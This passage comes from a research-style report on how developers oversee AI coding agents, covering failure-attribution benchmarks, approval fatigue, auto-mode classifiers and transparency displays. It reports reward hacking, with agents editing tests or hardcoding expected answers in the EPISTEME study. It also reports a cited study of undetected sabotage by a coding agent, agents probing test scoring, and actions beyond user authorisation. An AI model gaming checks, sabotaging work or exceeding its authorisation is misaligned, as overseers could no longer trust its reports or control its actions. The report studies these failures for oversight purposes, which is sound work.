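Most of the fall came before any of the three changes. The lower effort setting could have contributed to the smaller decline in March. The bug overlapped with only the last week of data, and the limit on words took effect two weeks after the data ended. Anthropic may still have explained most users' complaints correctly, since it was investigating reports that began in early March, but its explanation does not account for what happened in these logs in February.

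Adaptive thinking fits the timing better, and Cherny found some evidence that it was at fault in other sessions. A Hacker News user gave him the IDs of five conversations that had gone badly. Anthropic's records showed that the effort setting had been high throughout. The model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off. One person reported a huge improvement, but the user who had supplied the IDs soon posted more bad results with it turned off.

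### Other explanations for the same counts

According to the analysis, Vanik also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to running five to ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. Its percentages imply that the agents made about 80 edits a day in the first period, 620 in the second and 930 in the third. The good results therefore come from a small amount of work, and most of the bad ones come from different tasks.

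More delegation could reduce the number of reads per edit even if the agents were just as careful. If a subagent reads a file and the main agent then edits it, an analysis that treats their records separately will count an edit to an unread file. By March, subagents accounted for 26% of requests to the model. An agent can also read a file with a shell command, which may not count as a read. Vanik doesn't explain how the analysis handled either case. A fairer comparison would use the same project, similar tasks and the same number of agents.

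The data may come from only one person. Laurenzo wrote that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences, but Vanik calls the logs "my extensive data". He also says that Claude deleted his January logs, which held much of his work from the period he considered normal.

Claude also wrote the analysis, which is a reason to check it. It reports 1,498 requests to the model in all of February, but its other figures imply about 16,000 tool calls between 30 January and 12 February. One request can produce several tool calls, but an average of more than ten is hard to believe. The read and edit counts may still be right, since a simple program can produce them, but somebody with the original files would have to repeat the count to confirm them.

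The logs were good evidence that the agents' behaviour had changed, but could not show why. Finding the cause requires changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. Anthropic did this with the word limit, removing lines from the model's instructions one at a time and repeating its evaluations. Vanik's team could have run the same tasks with adaptive thinking on and off.

Anthropic had trouble too, despite having far more data. The three changes affected different users at different times, and Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most terminal sessions, so its staff didn't see it even when they tested the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic credited users who had sent feedback from inside the program or posted specific, reproducible examples.

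The bug also shows why the model's output isn't always enough to explain a failure. The fault was in what the harness left out of its requests. Commenting on the postmortem, Willison (2026) stressed that the models were not to blame. He had 11 idle sessions open and estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Developers more often use a log to find out why a single run failed. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. They collected 184 failed runs in which several agents worked together on a question, usually by searching the web. They then asked models to identify the agent and the step responsible for each failure.

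The task is slow and uncertain even for experts. Three of them spent 84 hours labelling the failures, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Accuracy on this benchmark, Who&When, means agreement with those labels.

GPT-4o identified the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once. It found the exact step most often when it read the log one step at a time, but still only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, its accuracy was close to zero.

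Newer methods do better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model work out which steps used information from which earlier steps, then trace a suspected error forwards and backwards. The table shows results for one 2026 model, GLM-5.2, on the same 184 failures.

| | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole log in one prompt | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
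| One step at a time | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

DeFA finds the exact step nearly three times as often as a single prompt, but its lead almost disappears if an answer within three steps counts as correct. An answer that close may be good enough for a developer who only needs to know where to start reading. However, about two-thirds of these runs have ten steps or fewer, so a guess near the middle will often be within three steps. *FALAT* (2026), which uses a similar method, found the exact step in 46.0% of the short runs and 29.1% of the long ones, which come from a more elaborate system.

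Scores are much higher when researchers plant the error. According to *ReCast* (2026), a newer benchmark called Who&When Pro starts with successful runs and inserts a mistake that makes each one fail, so the correct answer is more certain than one based on an expert's judgment. DeFA found the exact step in 80.3% of 300 such runs, and a single prompt found it in 69.7%. But DeFA named the right kind of error only 41.0% of the time. Planted errors may also stand out more than the mistakes agents make on their own.

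Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer-service runs to find the action after which success became impossible. They found one in only 66 runs, or 11.1%. Usually the agent had stopped too early. Researchers often label the last step as the error in such cases, so a rule that always picks the last step scored between 67% and 96% on their data without reading the runs. A coding agent that stops after running 12 of 44 tests fails in the same way, and a developer won't find a bad command in its log.

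In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) asked models to find every error in a log instead of a single cause. Their 148 logs, some from agents fixing real software bugs, contain 841 labelled errors. The best model they tested scored 11% for identifying both the location and the type of an error. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with GPT-5.4 in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*.

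| Errors reported with the right place and type | Research tasks | Software tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 reads the whole log | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4 judges each step separately, with some checks on the whole run | 61.6% | 63.8% |

The same model did far better when it examined one step at a time, which is a good reason not to paste a long log into a chat and ask what went wrong. The second row needs some caution because Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which built the system they tested. The score also measures only how many reported errors were real and ignores errors the system missed.

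A log that records only what agents write and do leaves out some of the most useful evidence about a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 220 failures, including 44 by a coding agent. A model that could search the full logs found the decisive step 30% of the time. Without the instructions and messages that each agent had received, accuracy fell to 19%, and it fell to 17% when the researchers also removed the description of the system. Letting the model rerun parts of the task raised accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

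People can also use reruns to test their own suspicions. AGDebugger, which Epperson and colleagues presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI in 2025, lets a developer return to an earlier message between agents, edit it and continue from there. If the run now succeeds, the developer has good evidence that the message mattered. In a study with 14 people, this ability proved important for debugging. With a coding agent, the developer would also have to restore any files it had changed, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

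### Recording why an agent acted

Finding the step that caused a failure doesn't establish what the agent was trying to do. In August 2026, METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, using the agents' messages and reasoning as evidence of their motive. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how a test was scored, not to steal its answers. Their actions could have served either purpose. Messages between agents are useful evidence because other agents may act on them, which makes them part of what happened as well as a description of it. But they can still leave out an agent's real reasons, so METR was right to say only what the motive seemed to be.

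An investigator has to hope that the agents wrote down something relevant. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the model to give a reason for every tool call before the harness will run it. For a shell command, the model must also choose one of seven types. Three are for commands that should change nothing: collecting information, testing a hypothesis and verifying finished work. The other four are for setting up the environment, making a lasting change, reverting a change and cleaning up temporary files.

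Claude Code's model also writes a description beside each shell command, but EPISTEME's harness checks what the model declares by comparing the project's files before and after the call. Suppose an agent disables a test by commenting out one of its lines, and declares the command to be an experiment that changes nothing. The harness detects the changed file and records a contradiction where the agent can't edit it.

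Bobadilla and colleagues tested EPISTEME on programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. An honest agent should report the faulty test, because the only way to pass is to cheat, for example by editing the test or writing code that returns the expected wrong answer for that one input. Two models completed 400 runs.

| | Qwen3-235B | Mistral Large 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed runs | 197 | 203 |
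| Runs with cheating | 18 | 31 |
| Cheating stated in the agent's own reasons | 14 | 30 |
| Declared type contradicted by the effects | 1 | 2 |

The record exposed 44 of the 49 cheating runs (90%), and each time the agent had stated what it was doing. In one reason, for instance, an agent described replacing a formula with a table of expected values so that the tests would pass. The automatic check found contradictions in only three runs, all of which the agents' reasons had already exposed.

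The check found so little partly because the agents mostly edited code with a separate file tool. EPISTEME assigns those edits a type itself, so the model makes no claim that could be false. Requiring the model to choose a type would help only a little, because an agent that adds a table of expected answers can truthfully call it a lasting change. The harness can detect a false statement about whether files changed, but it can't detect whether the change was an honest solution.

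The 90% figure also doesn't measure how much cheating a reviewer would catch, because the researchers first identified the cheating runs and the calls responsible, and two people then judged whether the reasons for those calls disclosed it. A developer reading 400 records wouldn't know which calls to check. It also isn't clear how much requiring reasons added, because the researchers didn't run the same tasks without that requirement, and an ordinary diff would also show a table of expected answers.

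These agents had little reason to hide what they were doing, since the harness recorded problems without acting on them. An agent trying to deceive its user could give a harmless reason and declare the correct type. Bobadilla and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which 94% of developers failed to detect deliberate sabotage by a coding agent. Their own experiment doesn't test whether requiring agents to give reasons would lower that figure.

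## Whether developers look at what they are shown

The reasons and file paths an agent shows help only if someone reads them. Researchers have asked developers what they check, and Anthropic has published data on how often Claude Code's users approve, reject and interrupt the agent's actions.

### What developers say they check

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. While 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, only 20% logged or audited its actions. The survey also asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, and 35% of the 175 usable answers included a request for agents that show what they are doing and why. One person wanted "a persistent, reviewable action log". Claude Code, which 79% of the respondents used, already saves such a log on the user's disk, so wanting a record is weak evidence that someone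 will read it.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) got a much higher figure in *Let the Agent Do It?*, where 67% of the 115 software practitioners they surveyed said they check the agent's reasoning trace, logs or sequence of actions. But the 17 experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed in 2025 rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never deliberately looked at the reasoning, and those who opened it or the action log only glanced at it.

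Both results can be right. Someone who opened a log twice, after two bad failures, can truthfully say that they check logs. The interviewers asked people to describe what they did before, during and after a run, which makes it easier to tell an occasional check from a habit. However, 12 of the 17 interviewees worked for the same company, so their habits may not be typical.

Dhanorkar and Passi suggest that these developers had little need to watch because they split their work into small tasks, each run ended quickly, and they could review the result. The developers noticed trouble mainly from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long, which a developer can notice without seeing any file names.

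### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu and colleagues also asked how often developers approved seven types of agent action without close review. While 64% said they often did so for at least one type, only a minority did for any given type, from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% (64 of 105) often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% (65 of 97) of the others. This six-point gap could easily be chance, but the survey can't rule out a moderate benefit from careful code review, because a rough 95% interval runs from 19 points lower among the careful reviewers to 7 points higher. Many developers who read the code closely still approve commands without reading them closely.

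People who inspected diffs were an exception. They less often let the agent read secrets, access personal or confidential data, change deployment or production settings, or run destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve. That could explain why diff inspectors less often allowed changes to settings, but not why they less often allowed the agent to read secrets, which doesn't show up in a diff. People who inspect diffs may be more careful in general.

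Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none, although the latter group had only 46 people. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear of and how carefully they approve actions. Careless approval may lead to incidents, which people then know about, or experienced users may approve freely because they watch the agent and interrupt it instead.

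All of these figures are self-reports, and people may claim more care than they take. "Close review" can also mean different things to different people, and skipping it may be sensible when an agent repeatedly asks to run the same test command. The sample isn't random either, since participants came through social media, referrals and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies.

They also discarded 380 of the 583 submissions: 122 for reasons such as duplicates and failed attention checks, 251 because the person finished in under 13 minutes, and seven after individual review. Fast answers are often careless or automated, but some honest people work quickly. Impatient people may also be the ones who approve commands without reading them, so removing fast answers could have distorted the results. Serious distortion is less likely because the main results were in the same direction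 among the Prolific participants, none of whom were removed for speed.

### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares accounts with different amounts of experience, using records of Claude Code sessions instead of self-reports.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions in which the user approves every action automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
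| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead step in when something goes wrong. This fits what btown and other developers said about stopping an agent that had opened the wrong files. The Decoder, a technology news site, called the rise in interruptions slight, and both experienced and less experienced users interrupt fewer than 10% of turns.

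An interruption is decent evidence that a user was paying attention, but not that they were reading the actions. In 32% of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, which often requires having read something. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and a user can notice that a program is stuck without reading its output. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Users who approve every action by hand have less need to interrupt, because they can stop the agent by refusing a request.

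Approval prompts should be a better test of attention, because the agent waits for an answer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accepted 93% of them. The company attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop looking closely at what they approve. Its later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

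A high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that users are inattentive. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests and three of them are harmful. A user who reads every request and refuses only those three accepts 97%, but so does a user who refuses three at random and will probably approve all the harmful ones. The acceptance rate therefore doesn't measure how well a user tells harmful requests from safe ones.

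A high rejection rate is more informative than a low one. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they must be doing more than approving out of habit. This doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully than commands, because plans may need changes more often. But a plan is easier to judge than a long shell command, because it describes the work in terms of the user's goal.

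To measure attention directly, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. At some point in each session, Anthropic changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is the best available evidence that people often don't read commands even when they have to respond to them. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a command deleted everything. A developer with a week of uncommitted work might read commands more carefully. The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, but people who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random. The company was also arguing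 for a product that replaces these prompts, so an independent replication would be useful.

Salerno and colleagues found similar habits among the 107 people who answered their questions about permission requests. Of these, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. Reading selectively can be a sensible use of limited time, but developers may miss a dangerous request that looks routine.

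Many developers don't look at what they are shown. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in current products consist of a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that showed the command but not its effect on files. A few reports fell into both groups. The paper gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so even a developer who reads the line carefully may learn nothing about the danger. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so the counts don't show how often such approvals cause harm.

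Attention may also fade when people review finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked 400 people over 11,429 reviews of agent-proposed changes. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell. The trend followed each reviewer's experience rather than the date, so better models are an unlikely explanation. Reviewers may instead have learned which tasks agents do well and assigned more of those. The changes did not get smaller, but size is a crude measure of how much checking a change needs.

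### How much of the display is noise

An action on the screen is noise to a reader if seeing it would not change what they do. A payment module's file path may be noise to a new contractor but a clear warning to btown. Critics and defenders of Claude Code's shorter display argued about noise without estimating how much there was, and nobody seems to have measured it since. An invented example can show what the amount depends on.

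Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a session, a developer needs four seconds to read each one, and one in 500 is worth noticing. Then

*reading time per useful find = seconds per action ÷ share of actions worth noticing*

which gives 4 ÷ (1 ÷ 500) = 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. Now suppose a filter shows only a tenth of the actions but keeps 90% of the useful ones. The developer reads a tenth as much and finds nine-tenths as many, so each find takes 2,000 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 222 seconds, or just under four minutes.

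| | Every action | Filtered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions shown per session | 200 | 20 |
| Reading time per session | 13 min 20 s | 1 min 20 s |
| Useful actions shown in 100 sessions | 40 | 36 |
| Useful actions hidden in 100 sessions | 0 | 4 |
| Reading time per useful find | 33 min | 3.7 min |

Spending 33 minutes per find can be worthwhile if a typical find prevents a day of repairs, but not if it is a file the agent would soon have discarded anyway. How often an action is worth noticing matters most, and this varies. If one action in 50 were worth noticing, reading everything would take just over three minutes per find, and few people would need a filter.

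The calculation also assumes that the reader notices every useful action shown, which is hard to believe given the test with planted commands. Suppose a reader notices half of the useful actions in the full list but 80% of those in the filtered one. Over 100 sessions, they would find 20 with the full list and about 29 with the filtered list, even though the filter hides four useful actions. Hiding actions can therefore help people catch more problems if their attention fades quickly enough.

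But even in the filtered list, only about one in 56 actions is worth noticing, so a developer would read nearly three sessions' worth of lines, on average, to find one. People might learn to ignore a list like that too.

### Choosing what to show

In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) asked 21 software engineers when they wanted a coding agent to check in with them. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. With so few people, the true share who prefer milestones could plausibly be from a third to nearly three-quarters. Other developers want frequent requests. Of those who answered Salerno and colleagues' permission questions, 22% refuse to give blanket permission and prefer to decide each time.

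Hedwig, the agent that Shukla and colleagues built, tries to learn how much oversight each developer wants. It scores every proposed action using 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it touches security and how often the developer has refused similar actions. In their demonstration, an action that scores above 0.90 goes ahead silently and appears only in a summary at the end. One that scores between 0.20 and 0.90 also goes ahead, but with a short line that the developer can inspect later. If the score is below 0.20, Hedwig stops and asks the developer. Each decision adjusts the scoring, so five approvals in one part of a project lead to fewer questions there, and three refusals lead to more. Developers can also set fixed rules that no score can override, such as never writing to a production folder.

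The researchers compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small tasks, using an invented cautious developer. Another model judged that this developer would want to review four of the 11 changes. Hedwig asked about six, including all four. Claude Code, which had the developer's preferences in a written instruction file, asked about two of the four. For an invented permissive developer who wanted no questions, Hedwig asked four and Claude Code asked none. No real developers tested Hedwig, each system did the tasks only once per invented developer, and Hedwig had already trained on sample decisions, so the comparison shows only that the method can work.

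A more basic problem with learning from approvals is that a tool may treat fatigue as trust. Hedwig infers that a developer wants fewer check-ins if they approve at least 90% of actions. Claude Code's users approve 93% to 97% of prompts, so a typical user would meet that threshold, as would many who had stopped reading. Salerno and colleagues warn designers that repeated approval may not reflect a stable preference. Hedwig also records how carefully a developer reviews changes, which could help it distinguish fatigue from trust, but nobody has tested whether it does.

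Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, uses a second model, the classifier, to check actions and block those it considers dangerous. Auto mode doesn't learn from the user's clicks. Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but removes the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. Hedwig's filter, by contrast, depends partly on the agent's own account, because the model's stated confidence raises an action's score.

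To select the right actions, a filter has to know several things that a list of commands doesn't contain:

- **The effect of the action.** The classifier has to work out what `python3 setup.py` will run, and Anthropic also tells it whether a project has uncommitted work that a command could destroy.
- **The surroundings.** Sending code to the team's private repository is routine, but sending the same code to a public one may be a leak.
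- **What the user asked for.** Deleting old branches is fine if the user requested it and alarming if the agent thought of it.
- **What the user knows.** Only btown knows which payment module he meant, unless he wrote it in the prompt.

Auto mode deals mainly with the first three. In the version that Anthropic first described, file reads and edits inside the project folder skipped the classifier, so it would not have checked an agent opening or editing the wrong payment module. A filter for dangerous actions therefore leaves developers to catch most mistakes of this kind, which are their most common reason for intervening. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

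A filter can also flag a harmless action or miss a harmful one. After a false alarm, the user has lost a little time and may take the next warning less seriously. Anthropic's classifier wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. Since auto mode blocks a flagged action instead of asking the user about it, the agent usually has to find another route. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

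Missing a dangerous action is worse than blocking a safe one. The classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. It usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" has asked for tidier proposed changes, but hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Another person could misread that request too, but the user wouldn't, because they know what they meant.

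Users will seldom find such misses themselves. In the invented example, the filter hides 180 actions per session, and only one hidden action in 4,500, or one every 25 sessions, is worth noticing. A developer who spot-checked the log would have to read for about five hours to find one. Vendors can measure misses much more easily by planting dangerous actions, as Anthropic did with its testers, and can publish how many the filter lets through.

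## Whether opaque agents make users anxious, and whether display relieves it

A filter that hides nine in ten of an agent's actions saves reading time, but users may feel uneasy about what they can't see. Developers describe at least four worries, and a display that relieves one may not relieve the others. Designers often treat them as a single problem and respond by showing more.

### Four worries and what would settle them

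| Worry | Display that could settle it |
| --- | --- |
| The agent is stuck | The current action, and the time since the last one finished |
| The agent is doing damage | The exact command and what it will change, before it runs |
| The vendor has changed the product without saying so | A dated notice, plus the version and settings in use |
| The user no longer understands the project | An explanation of how the changes fit together |

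Even the file count that Claude Code's critics disliked helps users who worry that the agent is stuck, since a rising number is better evidence of progress than a spinner, but it doesn't help users who fear that the agent is deleting files.

Users can't settle the third worry by viewing a single session, because an agent that reads fewer files than it did last month looks normal on any given day. Vanik needed thousands of saved sessions to measure the change. He would have learned more about the default effort setting from a notice on the day Anthropic lowered it than from any amount of watching.

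The fourth worry is the hardest to design for, because developers have to study a project to understand it. In the Vibe-GUIDE experiment, even a live graph of the project barely changed how well developers understood what they had built.

### Evidence that people have these worries

For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents every day. One said that a run might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". When people don't know how long a run should take, they can't easily tell a slow run from a stalled one. Ten of the 12 often watched the agent for mistakes, and one had stopped a run after seeing it look in the wrong folder. But watching often felt like wasted time, and most found the agent's traces illegible.

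There is less evidence on damage. According to Futurism's *Black Box AI*, a Bloomberg column by Olson (2026), *Anthropic’s Latest AIs Are Making Customers Uneasy*, reported that developers at Claude Code workshops in London in May were becoming concerned about how much autonomy agents have and who would be accountable if something went wrong. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic lands in London as AI-powered coding—and the anxieties around it—go mainstream*, described a calmer mood at Anthropic's London event. Engineers at startups were mostly happy with the product, though she added that this was perhaps to be expected given the host. Larger companies were less certain about what they could safely hand over.

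Both journalists reported conversations with people who had chosen to attend, so their accounts show that the worry exists but not how common it is. A list of file reads also wouldn't settle who is accountable.

Wu and colleagues found that 68% of the developers they surveyed were very or extremely concerned about leaking secrets, and 62% about unsafe commands. The survey gives some reason to suspect that the questions may have prompted concern that developers rarely feel at work. In 80 comparisons between a type of concern and a safeguard, such as restricting the agent's access, more concerned developers were never significantly more likely to use the safeguard.

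The worry about unannounced changes has the clearest history. Claude Code's performance declined in the spring of 2026, and LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports that Anthropic explained the decline about seven weeks after the first change that caused it. Kris Kang, a head of product at the software company JetBrains, told LeadDev that unannounced changes leave developers guessing whether the fault lies in their code, their prompt, the model or the tools around it. The guessing causes unease and also takes time, because a developer may rewrite a good prompt.

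Users also came up with their own explanations. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Quietly Reduced Thinking Power Without User Notice* quotes posts suggesting that a shortage of processors had forced Anthropic to ration its service. Both that explanation and Anthropic's stated aim of shortening waits could be true, but users could not check either one.

Later in the year, several users accused Claude of deliberately sabotaging AI research, according to *Användare hävdar att Claude försöker sabotera*, an article on the Swedish business site Realtid. One of them, the startup founder Pietro Schirano, said that the model admitted its mistakes when he confronted it but couldn't explain them. Anthropic denied training the model to sabotage anyone's work, but said that it had limited some research abilities in its Fable 5.2 model and that Claude sometimes becomes too cautious in long tasks.

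The accusation is unproven, and a model's admission is weak evidence for it, since the model may be agreeing with the user. But once users know that a vendor has limited some abilities, they can't tell from the screen, even with a full list of tool calls, whether a poor result comes from a limit or an ordinary mistake. The vendor would have to say which abilities it had limited, and someone independent would have to test the claim.

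The fourth worry appears in Wu and colleagues' results on strain. Agents reduced workload for 83% of respondents, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both. The most demanding activities were understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written (59%), tracking changes across files, sessions or agents (58%), and dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete (57%).

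These figures measure mental demand rather than anxiety, and people can enjoy demanding activities such as chess. Two other answers come closer to anxiety. 46% of respondents worried about being held responsible for code that they didn't fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs, and half sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. These people could already see the code but lacked the time to understand it, so showing them more of the agent's work could make the problem worse.

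Developers who found it harder to monitor agents while doing other work also tended to doubt their own way of working when they saw how productive others were with agents (correlation 0.37). Difficulty monitoring agents may cause self-doubt, or people who already doubt themselves may find monitoring harder. Strain and enjoyment can coexist, since about a quarter of respondents agreed both that agents had made coding more enjoyable and that they had made the work less satisfying.

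### Visible work makes waiting feel better

Designers often try to calm users by showing them the work being done, an idea that predates AI agents. In *The Labor Illusion* (2011), Buell and Norton tested simulated travel and dating websites, some of which displayed their work while users waited, such as the airlines being searched. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) report in *Worth the Wait?* that people who watched the display valued the service more than people who got identical results instantly, but that with the same display, they tended to value it less as the wait grew from 10 to 60 seconds. The benefit therefore came from seeing the work, not from waiting.

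A result more relevant to coding agents is that users valued the service more when it showed its search, but the number of sites it actually searched made no difference. Users were responding to the appearance of effort, which a company could have produced with much less work.

Chen and colleagues found a related effect in a French government service where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots' answers to the same question. When a model had answered a question before, the service randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared gradually, or showed a stored one all at once. Many texts were shown both ways, and among votes that picked a winner, the same text won 57% when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters also rated the instant version less complete and more often called it incorrect.

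The experiment shows how much presentation can change judgments of quality. If something similar happens with agents, developers might trust a result more because they watched the work scroll past, even if they checked none of it. But the votes don't show that people felt calmer, and gradual text may just be easier to read.

Visible reasoning can have this effect too. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a habit or a difficult feeling with a chatbot. For some participants, a "thinking" panel appeared for five seconds before each answer. One version of the panel expressed care for the user, and another promised expert guidance based on evidence. The researchers used the same instructions to generate the advice in every group.

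People found the chatbot warm and empathic when the panel expressed care, and trustworthy and competent when it promised expertise. Without a panel, they thought the chatbot had made little effort. The promise of expertise improved people's opinion of the chatbot even though it produced its advice the same way. A developer could similarly come to trust an agent that writes "I will carefully verify every edge case" before it has run any test, although debugging is very different from giving advice about personal problems.

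Yocco's *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)* gives examples from working products. An insurance company's agent displayed only "Calculating Claim Status" while it assessed photographs and a police report, and customers doubted that it had read the report. The company replaced the message with three specific ones, including one about reviewing the police report. Customers' confidence returned, although the wait was no shorter. In a study of a medical scheduling assistant, users faced a motionless screen for four seconds and asked whose calendar the agent was checking. Two short status messages reduced the anxiety they expressed.

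Yocco, a designer, describes cases in which his approach worked but gives no numbers. The cases make it believable that short messages can ease users' fear that an agent is stuck. He also says the insurance messages showed customers where to look if the assessment seemed wrong. That would be a benefit, but he doesn't report whether anyone caught more mistaken assessments.

### Involvement brings more work

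Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat, to give people something to do during the wait. It reads the agent's work as it runs and lists decisions the user never specified. Users can also discuss ideas there without affecting the agent. Sixteen people made web applications or short videos with and without Sidecar, in sessions where the typical wait was just over a minute.

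| Median rating (1 to 7) | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention felt fragmented | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Made progress while the agent worked | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

People left the agent's browser tab during 26 of 56 waits without Sidecar and 7 of 63 waits with it. One participant said that without Sidecar "your vigilance is everywhere", because an agent might stall or need an answer while she was doing something else.

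Six participants noticed an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. One realised what kind of game the agent was building in time to change it, but without the panel he didn't realise until he saw the finished screen. Sidecar therefore gave people some means of correcting the agent, which a reassuring status message doesn't. This evidence comes from participants' own accounts, as the researchers didn't plant errors and count how many the participants caught.

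Part of the higher mental demand was welcome, because it came from people thinking about their own task. But they also spent effort working out what the suggestions meant, and one described a loop in which each suggestion arrived before he had dealt with the last. Someone who already finds supervision exhausting might prefer not to watch the agent.

### When a display ought to cause alarm

An older driving experiment, *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (2015), distinguishes feeling better from performing better. Koo and colleagues put people in a driving simulator with automatic braking and varied the message they heard before the car braked. Some heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), and some heard both.

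Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Drivers preferred to hear only the reason, and they drove better with it. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings, so a company that chose its messages by asking drivers how they felt would have rejected the safest option.

The comparison with coding agents has limits. A driver can confirm an obstacle by looking up, but a user needs longer to check an agent's stated reason for opening `.env`, which may be false. A driver also has to respond within seconds. Still, the result shows that a display can be both useful and unpleasant.

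Some of Yocco's advice has this problem. He imagines a test user panicking at the message "Executing trade", which the team then changes to "Verifying sufficient funds". The new message is more accurate if the agent is checking the balance at that moment. But if the agent is about to spend the user's money, the user had good reason to panic, and the calmer wording removes the cue to press stop. Yocco also suggests showing people two wordings and asking which AI feels safer, but their answers can't show whether the wording they prefer is clearer or only more soothing.

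Suppose, with invented numbers, that users rate their worry from 1 to 10 and that one session in 20 goes wrong. Without a display, their average rating is 5 in good and bad sessions alike. Display A lowers it to 2 in both. Display B lowers it to 2 in good sessions and raises it to 8 in bad ones.

| | Good sessions | Bad sessions | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No display | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Display A | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
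| Display B | 2 | 8 | 2.3 |

A survey of average anxiety would favour a display that keeps users calm in every session over one that leaves them worried when the agent goes wrong, although only the second gives them a reason to intervene. A more useful measure is how much more users worry in bad sessions than in good ones. None of the experiments on waiting measured this. The closest evidence is from Magentic-UI, where a clearer display made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

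### Stopping, limiting and undoing

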